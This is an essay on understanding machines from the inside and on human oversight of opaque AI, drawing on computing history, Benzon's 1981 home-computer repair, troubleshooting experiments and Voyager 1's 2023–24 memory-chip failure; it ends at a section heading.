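# Understanding machines from the inside: repair, human control and the oversight of AI

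## The argument for understanding machines from the inside, and its main objection

Understanding a machine from the inside means knowing its parts and how they work together well enough to explain the machine, find its faults and change it. For much of the twentieth century, a curious owner could gain some of this understanding by taking the cover off a radio or looking inside a car engine, because the parts were large enough to see and a manual often named them. Many products are now sealed devices, which means their makers use glue, unusual screws or software to prevent or discourage opening, inspection and repair. AI is even harder to understand from the inside. A language model, which is an AI system that learns from text, produces its answers using billions of numbers called parameters. Training sets these numbers and no programmer writes them, so even the company that built a model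 often cannot say why it gave one answer rather than another.

People still have to oversee such systems, which means watching their behaviour with the knowledge and power to correct or stop them. Employers, regulators and AI companies all rely on this oversight. People have long disagreed about whether anyone can oversee a machine whose workings they cannot follow. Much of that dispute developed in arguments about factories, household goods and the large computer programs of the 1960s.

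### The argument in steps

The case for inside understanding runs like this:

1. Someone with inside understanding of a machine can diagnose it, that is, work back from a symptom to the part or step that caused it.
2. Someone who can diagnose a fault can repair the machine or correct what it does.
3. Being able to repair and correct gives people agency: they can act on the machine for their own purposes, whether to fix it, change it, refuse it or contest its results.
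4. Opacity, the condition of a system whose workings a given person cannot follow, takes away the understanding, and the diagnosis, repair and agency go with it.
5. People who oversee AI systems that are opaque to them therefore have less control than they appear to have.

Diagnosis leads to repair only for someone who also has tools, parts and permission. A doctor, for example, can identify a disease exactly and have no treatment for it. A more important gap in the argument is that inside understanding may be sufficient for diagnosis without being necessary, and opacity takes away control only where it is necessary. When a kitchen circuit keeps tripping, a householder can find the faulty appliance by unplugging them one at a time until the tripping stops, without knowing how any of them works inside. The strength of the argument therefore depends on how much people can diagnose with outside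 methods like this, which is far from obvious for a machine with more possible behaviours than anyone could try out.

*Incomprehensible Computer Systems* (Rosenberg, 1980), a master's thesis at MIT, gives some separate support to the conclusion about overseers. It describes people who work from the output of a large program they cannot trace, and who either redo the computer's work themselves or accept what it gives them. An overseer adds nothing by accepting everything, but redoing everything makes the machine pointless. This problem is smaller when an answer is much easier to check than to produce, as with a finished crossword, and greatest when checking takes as much work as producing the answer.

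### Five levels of knowledge

Understanding a toaster can mean being able to operate it, predict its behavior, diagnose its faults or repair it. Anyone can operate one with a lever and a dial. After a few weeks, the owner can also predict that frozen bread will need a higher setting and that the second round will come out darker than the first. If one side of the toast stays white, someone who can diagnose the fault knows that a separate wire heats each side, looks for the wire that isn't glowing, and checks it with a meter for a break. Repairing the toaster also takes a replacement part, a way into the case, and enough care to close it up without leaving a live wire against the metal.

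Rebuilding the toaster is harder. The psychologist Keil recounts in *Everyday Technology Is Becoming a Black Box. Is There a Cost?* how the British designer Thomas Thwaites tried to make one from raw materials. Thwaites needed a metallurgist to tell him where to find ore and a miner to give him 40 kilograms of it. His home-made furnace produced iron too poor to use, so he turned to a microwave-powered one. He could not make the plastic at all.

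Understanding a machine from the inside begins at the level of diagnosis, but the levels do not always come in order. An electrician may find the broken wire but have nowhere to buy another, while a repair shop may replace a whole assembly without learning what failed. Advocates of inside understanding also tend to undervalue prediction, which matters because much of oversight consists of noticing when a system is not behaving as usual. Requiring the ability to rebuild a machine from nothing would be too strict, since nobody could meet that standard.

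Joseph Weizenbaum, an MIT computer scientist and severe critic of programs that nobody understands, granted this point in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976), writing that "understanding something always means understanding it at a certain level". An actuary uses mathematics whose foundations he has almost certainly never studied, and everyone who makes change uses arithmetic without caring about its axioms. So the useful question about a machine is which level of understanding a given task requires.

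### Where opacity comes from

The sociologist Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), separated three sources of opacity. The first is secrecy, where a company or state hides the workings to protect a trade secret or to stop people from gaming the system. The second is technical illiteracy, where the code is open but most people cannot read it. The third is the nature and scale of machine learning, which can leave even a trained reader with full access unable to follow how the inputs led to the result. Disclosure helps against secrecy and teaching helps against illiteracy, but neither does much about the third source. If a company publishes its model's parameters, for example, they are no longer secret, but even trained readers may be unable to work out how those several billion numbers produce a result.

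Philosophers most often cite the definition of epistemic opacity in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods* (Humphreys, 2009). A process is epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they do not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, roughly those that bear on whether to believe the result. It is *essentially* opaque to someone if their nature makes it impossible for them to know all these elements. Humphreys had computer simulations in mind, whose calculations are too fast and too numerous for any person or group to reproduce.

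On this definition, opacity is relative to a person, so the same system can be opaque to one person and clear to another. Rosenberg had already made this point with an airline's booking system, which may be clear to the clerks who use it daily but baffling to the analysts who have to modify it. Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, adds that people differ in what they want from a system as well as in what they know, and that there is often no common standard for deciding which elements are relevant.

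Knowing *all* the relevant elements is a very strict demand, but it can be relaxed almost at will by changing what counts as "relevant". An official who must decide whether to suspend a program that scores loan applicants needs to know whether it penalises people for their race, but has no use for the value of each parameter. Many disputes over whether AI is a "black box" are really about which elements matter, and for whom. Greif also reports a distinction, due to the philosopher Boge, between not knowing how a model operates and not knowing what in the world it represents. Progress on one need not bring progress on the other. For example, someone could trace every calculation in a model and still not know what feature of an applicant it had picked up.

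### What people lose when they cannot look inside

Around 1980, computer users who called a machine "transparent" meant that they could look past its surface to the mechanism, as a driver can by opening the hood of a car. Apple's Macintosh, released in 1984, put icons and windows in front of the mechanism, and its users called it transparent because they could see at once how to make it work. The sociologist Sherry Turkle described this change in *Seeing Through Computers* (1997), an article for The American Prospect. One of her examples is a giant walk-through computer at Boston's Computer Museum. When it opened in 1990, visitors could follow a command to a route-finding program down through layers of software to the electrons on a chip. Many didn't grasp the layers at all. For the 1995 version, a younger staff preferred to explain what a disk drive does, and they left out the algorithm,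 the step-by-step procedure the program used to find its route.

Turkle worried that people who know only the surface lose the means to object. A tenth-grader named Marcia, proud of her skill at the city-planning game SimCity, gave her a list of its most useful rules, among them that raising taxes always leads to riots. A programmer had chosen that rule, but Marcia had no way of asking how the game might look with a different one. A physicist at MIT similarly complained that students who bought ready-made simulations would not know where or how to look for the problem if the underlying assumptions were wrong. This failure of diagnosis fits the argument well, but the evidence is anecdotal. Turkle talked to people and watched them, and did not test whether students who could program were any harder to mislead.

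Larger hopes for understanding machines from the inside were mostly not met. Turkle (1984), in *The Second Self*, described early home computer owners who believed that people who mastered something so complex would go on to demand openness from their governments. In the introduction to a later edition, Turkle judged that this had mostly not happened. Control over a machine does not seem to lead by itself to control over other things.

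Weizenbaum's (1972) complaint was more about power than education. *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* contrasted two kinds of program. Mathlab, which did applied mathematics, was based on explicit theory. Unless there was a programming error, a user who thought a result was wrong was disagreeing with a piece of mathematics and could argue the point. Teams had patched together the programs that helped choose targets in Vietnam over years, and most of the original programmers had left by the time the military used them.

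Weizenbaum saw two consequences. The first is that officials make decisions by rules that no one knows explicitly, and these rules become immune to change because anyone who alters a system without understanding it will probably break it. The second is that no one is responsible for the decisions any more. When Weizenbaum's father settled arguments by saying "it is written", his son could at least read the text, imagine its author and disagree with him, but a program with no identifiable author gives people no one to disagree with.

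This is still the most forceful statement of how opacity affects oversight, but it overreaches in one place, because programmers do change and replace huge old systems, if slowly and at great expense. The programs that alarmed Weizenbaum also look small now. According to an essay in Eurozine, he said in 1987 that nobody could ever properly comprehend Globus, a simulation of the world economy in about ten thousand lines of code. The Firefox browser has around ten million. People have lived with incomprehensible software for half a century, though the essay also notes that this does not prove it harmless.

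Two other writers valued understanding machines from the inside for what it does to the person who has that understanding. The French philosopher Gilbert Simondon, in *On the Mode of Existence of Technical Objects* (1958), argued that modern culture is alienated from its machines because it does not understand them, and so treats them either as mere tools or as menacing robots. Marx had attributed workers' alienation to other people owning the machines. Simondon thought this explanation did not go deep enough, since an owner who knows a machine only through the profit it makes is as alienated from it as the worker who operates it.

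Matthew Crawford, a philosopher who has also worked as a motorcycle mechanic, makes a more everyday case in *Shop Class as Soulcraft* (2009). He argues that people who can mend their own things depend less on distant companies, and that repair disciplines their judgement because whether a motorcycle starts does not depend on what the mechanic would like to believe.

Both may well be right, but an overseer of AI could disregard them. They describe a good way of living with machines, but neither shows that a society whose members lived that way would govern its machines any better. Keil regrets that children can no longer learn by taking devices apart, but leaves open whether the effect on their thinking will be bad, good or negligible.

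### The objection from the division of labour

The main objection to this argument is that people get more done by understanding less of it themselves, which is hard to dispute. A. N. Whitehead, in *An Introduction to Mathematics* (1911), attacked the copybook advice that people should always think about what they are doing. He held that progress comes from adding to the important things people can do without thought. Good notation lets a schoolchild do, almost by reflex, a calculation that would once have been difficult for a scholar. He compared thinking to a cavalry charge, which a commander can order only rarely and should save for the decisive moment.

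Trade extends what a society can do, much as notation extends what one mind can do. Adam Smith wrote in 1776 that the number of people who help to supply even a day-labourer with his few goods "exceeds all computation". The essay *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* traces *I, Pencil*, Leonard Read's 1958 fable, to that passage. In the fable, no one knows how to make a pencil, since the logger knows nothing about graphite and the graphite miner knows nothing about lacquer. Knowledge of an electric grid is divided in the same way on a larger scale, with some people balancing supply and demand by the minute and others designing the transformers. Thwaites's toaster project left him convinced that everyone relies on everyone else and that the dream of self-sufficiency is somewhat absurd.

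The strongest form of the objection reverses the argument for understanding machines from the inside. If agency is the ability to act for one's own purposes, the division of labour has been its greatest source, and a patient who refused antibiotics until she had mastered pharmacology would be no freer for it. Relying on specialists also doesn't have to mean trusting them blindly. Eurozine describes how builders of fly-by-wire aircraft, in which electronics carry the pilot's commands to the control surfaces, install the critical systems two, three or even four times over. Separate teams write different software, which runs partly on different hardware, and where there are three systems, two that agree can overrule the third. Testers also have many methods that require no knowledge of a program's inner workings. Relying on answers that work before anyone can say why creates what the legal scholar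 Jonathan Zittrain calls intellectual debt, but people have relied on such answers before and often found the explanations later.

Some of the teachers Turkle met in 1996 would have accepted the objection for cars and telephones but rejected it for computers. Marcia's tax riots are probably the best reason to treat computing as an exception. A telephone only carries its owner's words, whereas a program can have its author's beliefs about the world built into it, and a user who does not know they are there cannot dispute them.

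### Somebody must still understand

The more general reply is that the division of labour still depends on inside understanding, but spreads it among many people. If the graphite is bad, someone at the mine can find out why. *On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor* gives the historical example of the mathematical tables that Gaspard de Prony organised during the French Revolution. Prony broke the work into small steps. Each human calculator needed to understand only their own step, but a master mathematician could in principle check them all. Charles Babbage modelled a calculating engine on this system.

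That arrangement can easily become one where nobody can check. According to a Eurozine essay, the Polish writer Stanisław Lem saw this possibility in 1964. He noted that only society as a whole knows how to build all its machinery, and that in future it might build machines whose structure no one knows. The essay's small present-day example is Scotland's largest telescope, at St Andrews, which depends heavily on one retired computer scientist. In his spare time, he has pieced together what five decades of modifications did to it, because the written records are fragmentary and scattered. The astronomers' trust in specialists is sound while he is available, but it will look much less sound if he no longer is, even though the telescope will be the same.

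Humphreys distinguishes two reasons why no one person may understand something. When scientists divide a proof or an experiment among themselves, the group understands all of it even though no single member does. Large computations are opaque for a different reason, and combining people's knowledge does not remove that opacity. A pencil is an example of the first kind, while a language model, as things stand, is largely an example of the second, so the comparison with pencils cannot settle the matter for AI. This does not mean that every overseer must be an engineer. The reply requires only that someone understands enough, that the overseer can reach that person, and that the person is free to speak and has no strong reason to mislead.

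The computer scientist Kroll (2018), in *The fallacy of inscrutability*, argues that calling machines unknowable excuses their owners too easily. Whoever deploys a system has judged it fit for its task and must have had reasons. Outsiders can demand those reasons, along with the design goals and test results, and can compare the system's inputs with its outputs, all without understanding the mechanism. Advertising companies may be unable to explain why a particular person saw a particular advertisement, but they measure clicks closely enough to know that the system makes money, and Kroll regards the missing explanation as a design choice. Kroll considers complexity a choice too, since aircraft are also complex and their builders still give robust guarantees. Kroll concedes that systems that learn from data are generally hard to understand as mechanisms, but calls it malpractice to deploy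 one without asking what it has actually learned.

Kroll has little faith in explanations produced after the fact, which can be just-so stories. In a 2016 case described in Eurozine, one program named the bird in a photograph and a second supplied a reason, such as a black cheek patch. The reason did not describe how the first program had reached its answer, although it sounded as if it did.

Kroll's argument seems right for a system with one job. A bank can test whether a credit model is fit for granting credit, and is to blame if it doesn't. The argument applies less well to a general-purpose language model, because people put it to thousands of uses that its maker never listed, and for many of these nobody has judged whether it is fit. The argument also does more to identify who should answer for opacity than to help the people who face it. A rejected loan applicant finds the system just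 as opaque whether the bank chose the opacity or could not avoid it.

When a machine fails, or someone claims to have it under control, there are therefore three questions to ask. Who understood the machine, and at which level? Who had access to the diagrams, code, records or people needed to diagnose it? And who had the power to repair it, overrule it or switch it off? These are often different people. A retired electrician may know exactly why a toaster fails but be unable to open its riveted case. The manufacturer has the drawings but no reason to look at them. The owner understands neither the drawings nor the fault but can always pull out the plug, which is usually enough with a toaster.

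## Home computers that came with circuit diagrams

In the summer of 1981 Bill Benzon was working on a NASA project and had brought along his home computer, a Northstar Horizon. One day the images on its screen stopped making sense. A friend who was a computer enthusiast had written software for the machine, but Benzon was not an engineer and, by his own account, knew almost nothing about circuits. He repaired the computer anyway, though he never managed to fix another one.

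The Horizon was a heavy aluminium box with a plywood cover. Anyone who lifted the cover could see the circuit boards standing in their slots, with the processor on one and the memory on another. The manual contained circuit diagrams for the boards.

### From a scrambled screen to a single chip

A dead power supply or a loose plug usually leaves the screen blank, whereas a scrambled picture suggests that most of the machine is still running. Benzon knew that the processor board carried a synchronization chip, which keeps signals in step with one another. Screens of that period drew their picture one line at a time, so signals that arrived out of step could put parts of it in the wrong places, and Benzon thought the images looked like that kind of fault. To test the idea, he took out the board, used the diagram to find the chip, pulled it from its socket, pushed it back in and put the board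 back. When he switched the machine on, the display worked again.

Benzon went from symptom to hypothesis to test, as a good technician would, but he says he was guessing, based on odd things he had heard and read. His guess may have been wrong. Levin and Miyake (1996), in *Care and Repair of Your Computer*, a guide for novices, explain why reseating a chip works. Corrosion builds up between the chip's metal legs and the holes of the socket until they no longer make good contact, and moving the legs scrapes it away. The metal fingers along the edge of a circuit board corrode in the same way where they plug into the slot, and reseating the board fixes that too. Benzon reseated the chip and the board together, so the bad contact could have been at the edge of the board rather than at the synchronization chip. To find out, he would have had to reseat the board first without touching the chip,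 and once the screen worked he had no reason to go back and check.

Levin and Miyake's method requires even less knowledge than Benzon had. The novice checks the connections, then swaps parts with an identical working computer, starting at the wall socket and moving inwards to the monitor, the boards and finally the chips. To find a faulty chip, the novice swaps half the chips on a board. If the fault moves to the other computer, it is in that half, which the novice then divides again, so finding one faulty chip among sixteen takes only four rounds. The novice can then buy a replacement at an electronics shop for 60 cents without knowing what the chip does. This method would also have fixed Benzon's machine, but it would have taken patience and a second Horizon, which the diagram let him do without.

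Benzon could make the repair largely because the machine was easy to inspect and understand. Its makers had provided a cover that lifted off, a circuit diagram and a chip that could be pulled from its socket, so he could test a guess quickly. If he had picked the wrong chip, he would have lost a few minutes and could have tried another.

In the online discussion where Benzon told this story, another computer user described two recent visits to repair shops. The first was about a computer that would no longer start, apparently because of its hard disk. The customer expected the staff to connect the disk to a working computer by cable and copy the files off it. The staff confirmed that the computer didn't start but could do nothing more. As far as the customer could tell, they knew how to reinstall Windows and run diagnostic and antivirus programs. On the second visit, to a phone shop, the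 customer asked the staff to retrieve the contacts and text messages from an old phone. That shop replaced broken glass but sent anything more serious to an authorised service provider.

Sealed devices don't explain the hard disk case. If the customer was right, a cable and a few commands were worth trying, and nobody at the shop knew to try them. The customer was angry but also saw the business sense in it. A reinstallation fixes most people's computer troubles, and most broken phones need new glass or a new battery, so a shop can teach its staff those jobs and make a living. Component-level repair had been in decline for some time. Levin and Miyake wrote in 1996 that even expert repairers usually stopped at the circuit board, which they replaced and sent back to the manufacturer or threw away.

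### What an owner could read

Legibility is how well someone with the right training and access can read a system's workings. The Apple II, which went on sale in 1977, was highly legible. Its chips sat in sockets, and Apple's reference manual included the circuit diagram and a listing of the small built-in program that ran the machine at the lowest level. Its processor, the 6502, had about 3,500 transistors, the tiny switches that make up a chip. The M4, which Apple introduced in 2024 and uses in its laptops, has 28 billion. Looking at one transistor every second, a person would get through the 6502 in about an hour and the M4 in nearly 900 years.

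The computer stored everything in numbered memory cells, each holding a number from 0 to 255, and the manual also listed what many of them were for. In BASIC, the programming language that came with the machine, the command PEEK read a cell and POKE wrote to one. Cell 1024 held the character in the top left corner of the screen, so typing POKE 1024,193 put a capital A there.

A child could play with this command, but it could also help diagnose faults. If the corner of the screen showed the wrong character afterwards, the owner could read the cell back with PEEK. If the result was 193, the memory had kept the right number and the fault was probably in the circuits that turned numbers into letters. Any other result suggested a fault in the memory itself, or a program that had overwritten it. This check divided the machine into two parts and could rule one out, much as Levin and Miyake's novice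 does by swapping half the chips.

The chips in these machines were sealed, as they are now, and the circuit diagrams showed what each chip connected to but not the transistors inside it. Still, owners could trace the circuits of the Apple II and the Horizon down to parts that were large enough to pick up, few enough to list and cheap enough to replace. Current phones and laptops combine most of those parts into a few chips.

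### Why makers integrated and sealed

Most of the reasons for this had nothing to do with keeping owners out. One was cost. A factory forms all the transistors on a chip together, so a few thousand more add almost nothing to the price, while every separate chip needs its own package, place on the board and test.

Faster processors were another reason to put more parts on one chip. The Apple II's processor ran at about a million cycles a second. Light travels 300 metres in a millionth of a second, so it hardly mattered how far apart two parts were on the board. At four billion cycles a second, a common speed for a laptop chip, light travels only about seven and a half centimetres per cycle, and electrical signals are slower. Parts that have to exchange signals within one cycle must therefore be very close together, usually on the same chip. This also makes the machine smaller.

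Reliability is the most awkward of the reasons for anyone who admires Benzon's repair. A chip with forty legs in a socket has forty contacts that can corrode, and soldering the chip to the board eliminates them. If corrosion caused the trouble in 1981, the kind of plug-in connection that made the repair easy had also made it necessary. Most owners would surely prefer a computer whose chips never need reseating to one whose chips are easy to reseat.

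Someone who mistyped a POKE command on an Apple II could crash the machine and lose an evening's work. Modern operating systems stop one program from writing to another's memory, and usually from reading it. This protects owners from other people's programs, which matters more on a computer that holds bank details and is connected to the internet, but it also ended the casual tinkering.

People lost some of their knowledge of machines when they could no longer replace the parts. In *Black Box*, an episode of a University of Houston radio series about engineering, John Lienhard recalls that his family kept spare radio tubes on the shelf like light bulbs when he was a child. When a transistor fails in a later radio, people replace the whole radio. Lienhard thinks that radios taught a whole generation about electronic circuits, and that cars taught it about mechanics. He is most chilled by a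 label he says appears on some machines: "No replaceable parts. Do not open."

That label conflates parts that cannot be replaced with parts that makers have chosen to make hard to replace. Integration explains the first kind, since nobody can replace one transistor among billions. A maker needs other reasons to glue in a battery, which wears out in a few years whatever the processor is like, or to write software that rejects a spare part.

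A professor of computing at Middlesex University, writing in Times Higher Education, was impatient with this kind of nostalgia. The professor argued that educated Edwardians had to know about engines because engines were unreliable and few people had a spare, whereas engines now worked so well that nobody thought about the couple in every fax machine. The professor took the thick computer manuals in bookshops as evidence that computers did not yet work properly, and thought that people who became "computer literate" were delaying improvement. By accepting that using a computer was their own responsibility, they gave manufacturers a scapegoat for bad design. The professor owned three Casio calculators that gave three different answers to the same keystrokes, 1 + 25 %. Users could study how each calculator arrived at its answer, but it would be better if Casio made them agree.

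This is right about operation. Nobody should need a circuit diagram to write a letter, and much of what passed for computer literacy consisted of working around other people's mistakes. It is less convincing about everything else an owner might want to do. The professor's own example of progress is the car industry of the 1960s, which blamed drivers for accidents until Ralph Nader and others campaigned for safer cars. But Nader's book *Unsafe at Any Speed* opens with the rear suspension of one model, the Chevrolet Corvair. Drivers did not have to become mechanics, but somebody outside the company had to know how the suspension worked and why it was dangerous. Complaining effectively about a bad design also takes some understanding of how the machine works inside, though a few people can have that understanding on everyone's behalf.

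### Learning a control panel with and without a diagram

Benzon's repair is a single success, and people seldom report the repairs that failed. Psychologists were meanwhile testing the general claim. Kieras and Bovair (1983), in *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, used a control panel with a power switch, a selector knob, two push buttons and four indicator lights. Forty people learned ten procedures for making one of the lights flash, two for normal conditions and eight for malfunctions. Some malfunctions could not be overcome, and the procedures for those ended in a shutdown.

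Half the group learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied how the device was supposed to work, from a diagram and a story. They read that the panel controlled a weapon on the starship *Enterprise*. Power flowed from the ship through a booster to two stores called accumulators, and a knob selected which accumulator fed the weapon. The lights showed which components were working and receiving power. Both halves then received the same training.

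Those who knew the model took 194 seconds on average to learn a procedure, and the rote learners took 270. In later tests, those who knew the model carried out a correct procedure 80% of the time, against 67% for the rote learners. Kieras and Bovair had made four of the procedures inefficient, so that someone who understood the lights could see at once that certain steps were pointless. A week after the training, the people with the model took these shortcuts in 48% of the cases where one existed, and the rote learners in 16%.

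However, learning the model took 1,141 seconds on average and saved about 760 seconds over the ten procedures, so it increased total training time. At that rate, it would have taken about fifteen procedures to make up the time spent learning the model.

The model also failed to help with one of the malfunctions, although it contained everything needed for the diagnosis. When the weapon itself was broken, the light for the main accumulator still came on, which showed that power had got that far and that switching to the other accumulator could not help. Most people in both groups tried it anyway, and a week later only 11% of those with the model handled the situation correctly, compared with 21% of rote learners. Kieras and Bovair think people had reduced the malfunction procedures to the single rule of always trying the other accumulator before giving up.

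In a second experiment, ten people had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. The five with the model took an average of 7.4 actions to make the light flash, when the minimum for the method they chose was 7. Four of the five without it took an average of 26. Some of them pressed buttons with the power off, or pressed both buttons at once. They were also more inclined to think the device was random, and several suspected the experimenters of changing the rules. But by their third run through the malfunctions, they needed no more actions than the model group had needed on its second. On a panel this small, people can learn to do as well by trial and error, though with more frustration.

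The model had combined a diagram, a story and some explanation of why the parts were there, so any of them might have produced the benefit. Kieras (1984) separated them in *A Simulation Model for Procedure Inference From a Mental Model*. One group learned only how the parts were connected, with dull names for the parts and no starship. Another learned about the *Enterprise* and its physics, including antimatter and a special way of storing energy, but nothing about the controls. A third learned about both the starship and the connections, and a fourth learned about neither.

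| What people had learned | Average actions needed per situation |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the workings | 24.3 |
| General principles and the story | 17.7 |
| Connections between parts and controls | 6.3 |
| Connections and the story | 6.3 |

Knowing the connections cut the work by about two thirds, and it made no difference whether the parts had exciting names. The gap between 24.3 and 17.7 was not statistically significant, but with only five people in each of those two groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. Imaginary physics is also a hard test for theory, because nobody can connect it with anything they already know. There is other evidence about real theory.

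### Theory, wiring and practice

In 1985 Nancy Morris and William Rouse reviewed the research on troubleshooting. According to *Troubleshooting*, a short guide for designers of training courses, they concluded that teaching theoretical principles is not an effective way to train good troubleshooters. People did better when they got explicit guidance on how to apply what they knew about the system, or a troubleshooting strategy written as a procedure to follow. They did worse as systems became more complex or time ran short.

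Morris had done an experiment of this kind herself, in *Human Problem Solving in Process Control* (1983). Participants ran a simulated factory in which fluid flowed through a series of tanks and valves, and had to find faults as they occurred. Some received only minimal instructions. Others also learned the principles behind the plant's behaviour, a set of operating procedures, or both with an explanation of how they related. A written test at the end confirmed that the groups knew different things, yet all of them produced about the same amount. Those with procedures kept the plant steadier, while the principles had no apparent effect. The groups also did not differ in diagnosing unfamiliar faults, although defenders of theory usually say it is useful when something happens that no procedure covers.

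Jelsma and Bijlstra (1990), in *Process*, also concluded from research with this simulated plant and two similar programs that traditional training emphasized theory more than its value to operators justified. They warned that such simplified simulations may not be valid guides to real plants, so they built a more realistic simulation of an alcohol distillery.

Evidence from real jobs supports this. Conner and Hassebrock (1991), in *Troubleshooting Assessment and Enhancement (TAE) Program*, reviewed decades of attempts by the American armed forces to predict who would be good at technical work. Written tests that focused on theory and terminology were poor at predicting performance on samples of the job, while tests built around what the job required did better. In one set of results, months spent on the job predicted this performance better than scores on a general aptitude test did. The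 correlations were 0.39 to 0.69 for months on the job and about 0.30 for the aptitude test, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one.

"Theory" has a narrow meaning in these findings, so they do not show that understanding a machine from the inside is overrated. In *Learning to Troubleshoot*, Jonassen and Hung (2006) distinguish the general principles behind a device, such as Ohm's law for electric circuits, from knowledge of the device itself: its parts, what each one does and how they affect one another. In one study they cite, good and poor troubleshooters did not differ in their knowledge of principles. Experts differ from novices mainly in how much they know about the device and how well they have organised that knowledge, and in other studies knowledge of a system's layout predicted who would find the fault. Theory seems to help people move to a different kind of system. Jonassen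 and Hung add that experts rely less on both kinds of knowledge as they gain experience, because they remember similar cases; a mechanic who has seen the same part fail in a dozen cars of one make, for example, does not reason from the diagram.

The evidence is not very solid. In *Troubleshooting in Engineering Education*, Romeo and Olewnik (2025) set out to update the 1985 review and found 52 papers that met their criteria. Half concerned electrical and computer engineering, most participants were undergraduates, and about a fifth of the papers contained no empirical study. Researchers know a fair amount about how students look for faults in circuits, but much less about how anyone else troubleshoots.

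People are also poor judges of how well they understand a machine's inner workings. In *The misunderstood limits of folk science* (2002), Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil asked people to rate their understanding of everyday devices such as zips, flush toilets and cylinder locks. Participants then wrote step-by-step explanations of how some of the devices worked and rated themselves again. Their ratings fell, which often surprised them. Ratings fell much less, or not at all, for film plots and procedures such as baking, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the result. Rozenblit and Keil called the effect an illusion of explanatory depth.

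The illusion was strongest for devices whose mechanisms are easy to see. People can work out parts of the explanation by looking at the device, and they mistake this for knowledge they already had. An owner who has lifted the cover and looked at the boards may therefore overestimate how well they understand the machine. Benzon seems to have escaped the illusion, since he says he was guessing. Attempting a repair on a machine like his also tests the owner's understanding in a way that a rating scale does not, because reseating a chip for the wrong reason will often leave the screen as scrambled as before.

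The evidence supports a more modest claim than enthusiasts usually make. It helps to know how the parts of a particular machine connect, and which controls and lights belong to which parts. This knowledge helps most when people have no practised routine, because the machine is new to them, something has broken, or they want it to do something unusual. Kieras and Bovair say that it can be quite superficial, and that for a telephone it is useless, since the routine is short and obvious. All this is a good reason to include a circuit diagram in a manual, as the Horizon's did, but it gives little support to courses on how computers work in general. Benzon only had to look something up in the diagram, not learn it.

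These results may not hold for much larger machines. The panel in the experiments had a handful of components, and its diagram fitted on one page. Kieras and Bovair warned that a very complex system might need a model so complex that learning it brought no advantage, and that someone who learned a model wrongly could end up worse off than someone who had never seen one.

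## Voyager 1: repairing a computer nobody can touch

Voyager 1 is a NASA space probe that left Earth on 5 September 1977, flew past Jupiter and Saturn, and entered interstellar space in 2012. Its computers, like Benzon's Horizon, date from the 1970s and consist of many separate chips on circuit boards. One of the computers failed in November 2023, when the probe was about 24 billion kilometres away. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), the centre in California that built the probe and runs it for NASA, took seven months to find the fault and work around it by radio.

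### From a stuck signal to one computer

Voyager 1 transmits a steady radio wave, called the carrier, with a pattern of ones and zeros imposed on it. On 14 November 2023 the carrier kept arriving, but the pattern became a meaningless sequence that repeated over and over. Linda Spilker, the mission's project scientist, compared it to a dial tone in Scientific American's *Voyager 1's Immortal Interstellar Requiem*.

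The carrier was reaching Earth, so the transmitter had power and the probe's dish was pointing the right way, which meant that the computer controlling the probe's orientation was working. According to NASA's *Engineers Working to Resolve Issue With Voyager 1 Computer*, the probe was also still receiving and executing commands. The fault therefore had to be somewhere in the path that data take before transmission. A computer called the flight data subsystem (FDS) gathers and packages readings from the instruments and the probe's own equipment, and a separate unit then puts the packages on the carrier. By December the team had ruled out the other possibilities and traced the fault to the FDS.

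The two easiest remedies, switching to a spare and restarting the machine, need almost no understanding of the computer. Voyager 1's spare FDS had failed in 1981, and the team tried a restart without success. Normally the engineers would next have asked for a readout of the computer's memory. Suzanne Dodd, the project manager, told Scientific American that the team had recovered before from flipped bits, in which a single one turns into a zero or the reverse. This time the engineers could not see the memory, because the computer they wanted to examine was the one that prepared the data for sending. Bruce Waggoner, the mission assurance manager at JPL, later said in the abstract for Grand Valley State University's public talk *Saving Voyager 1* that the team had "essentially no visibility into the state of the spacecraft".

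They could still send a command and see whether the signal changed. A command took 22.5 hours to arrive and the reply took as long to return, so the team usually sent one on a Friday and heard back by Sunday. That allowed about one attempt a week, or some fifteen before March. Benzon could test a guess in minutes and lost little if it was wrong, whereas a careless command to Voyager 1 might have made things worse. The engineers therefore first had to work out from decades-old documents what each command would do. In February, Hackaday's *Flipped Bit Could Mark The End Of Voyager 1's Interstellar Mission* (2024) reported that the engineers suspected a single corrupted bit. They were considering putting the probe into a mode it had last used when flying past planets, hoping this would show where the corruption was.

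### A readout that nobody recognised at first

On 1 March 2024 the team sent a command it called a "poke", which prompted the FDS to try different sequences in its software. If one part of the memory was corrupt, the computer might run properly by skipping it. One section of the reply, which arrived on 3 March, differed from the usual nonsense but was not in the normal format either. Engineers began decoding it on 7 March, and one from the Deep Space Network, the large antennas NASA uses to communicate with distant spacecraft, managed to read it. By 10 March they knew that it contained the entire memory of the FDS.

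NASA (2024) gave this account a few days after the discovery. By April, NASA's *Engineers Pinpoint Cause of Voyager 1 Issue, Are Working on Solution* described the poke as a command for the probe to send back a readout. The earlier version is probably the better guide to what the engineers expected, since people who had asked for a readout would hardly have needed a week to recognise one. The poke was an informed guess that didn't repair the probe but did help the engineers diagnose the fault.

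The team also had a readout from before the failure to compare with the new one. The method is the same as swapping parts with an identical working computer, except that the reference was an earlier copy of the same computer's memory. The team could find the differences without knowing what the numbers meant, but to tell which differences were damage, they had to know what each part of the memory held. The program's instructions should stay the same, but the memory also holds values that change as the program runs and data waiting to be sent.

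The comparison showed that about 3% of the memory was corrupt, and the engineers traced this to a single chip. EEJournal's *JPL Software Update Rescues Failing Voyager 1 Spacecraft* explains the failure using details from Jeff Mellstrom, a chief engineer at JPL. The FDS memory holds 8,192 words of 16 bits each. Each memory chip stores only 256 bits, so the memory needs 512 chips, and each chip supplies one bit to each of 256 words. An instruction with one unreliable bit is unusable, so losing one chip spoiled 256 of the 8,192 words, or 3.1%.

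The failed chip could no longer hold values, so the engineers had to stop using those 256 words of memory. If a stray particle had only flipped a bit, they could have written the correct value back. They never found out whether a particle had destroyed the chip or it had worn out after 46 years, but the repair was the same in either case.

### Moving the program

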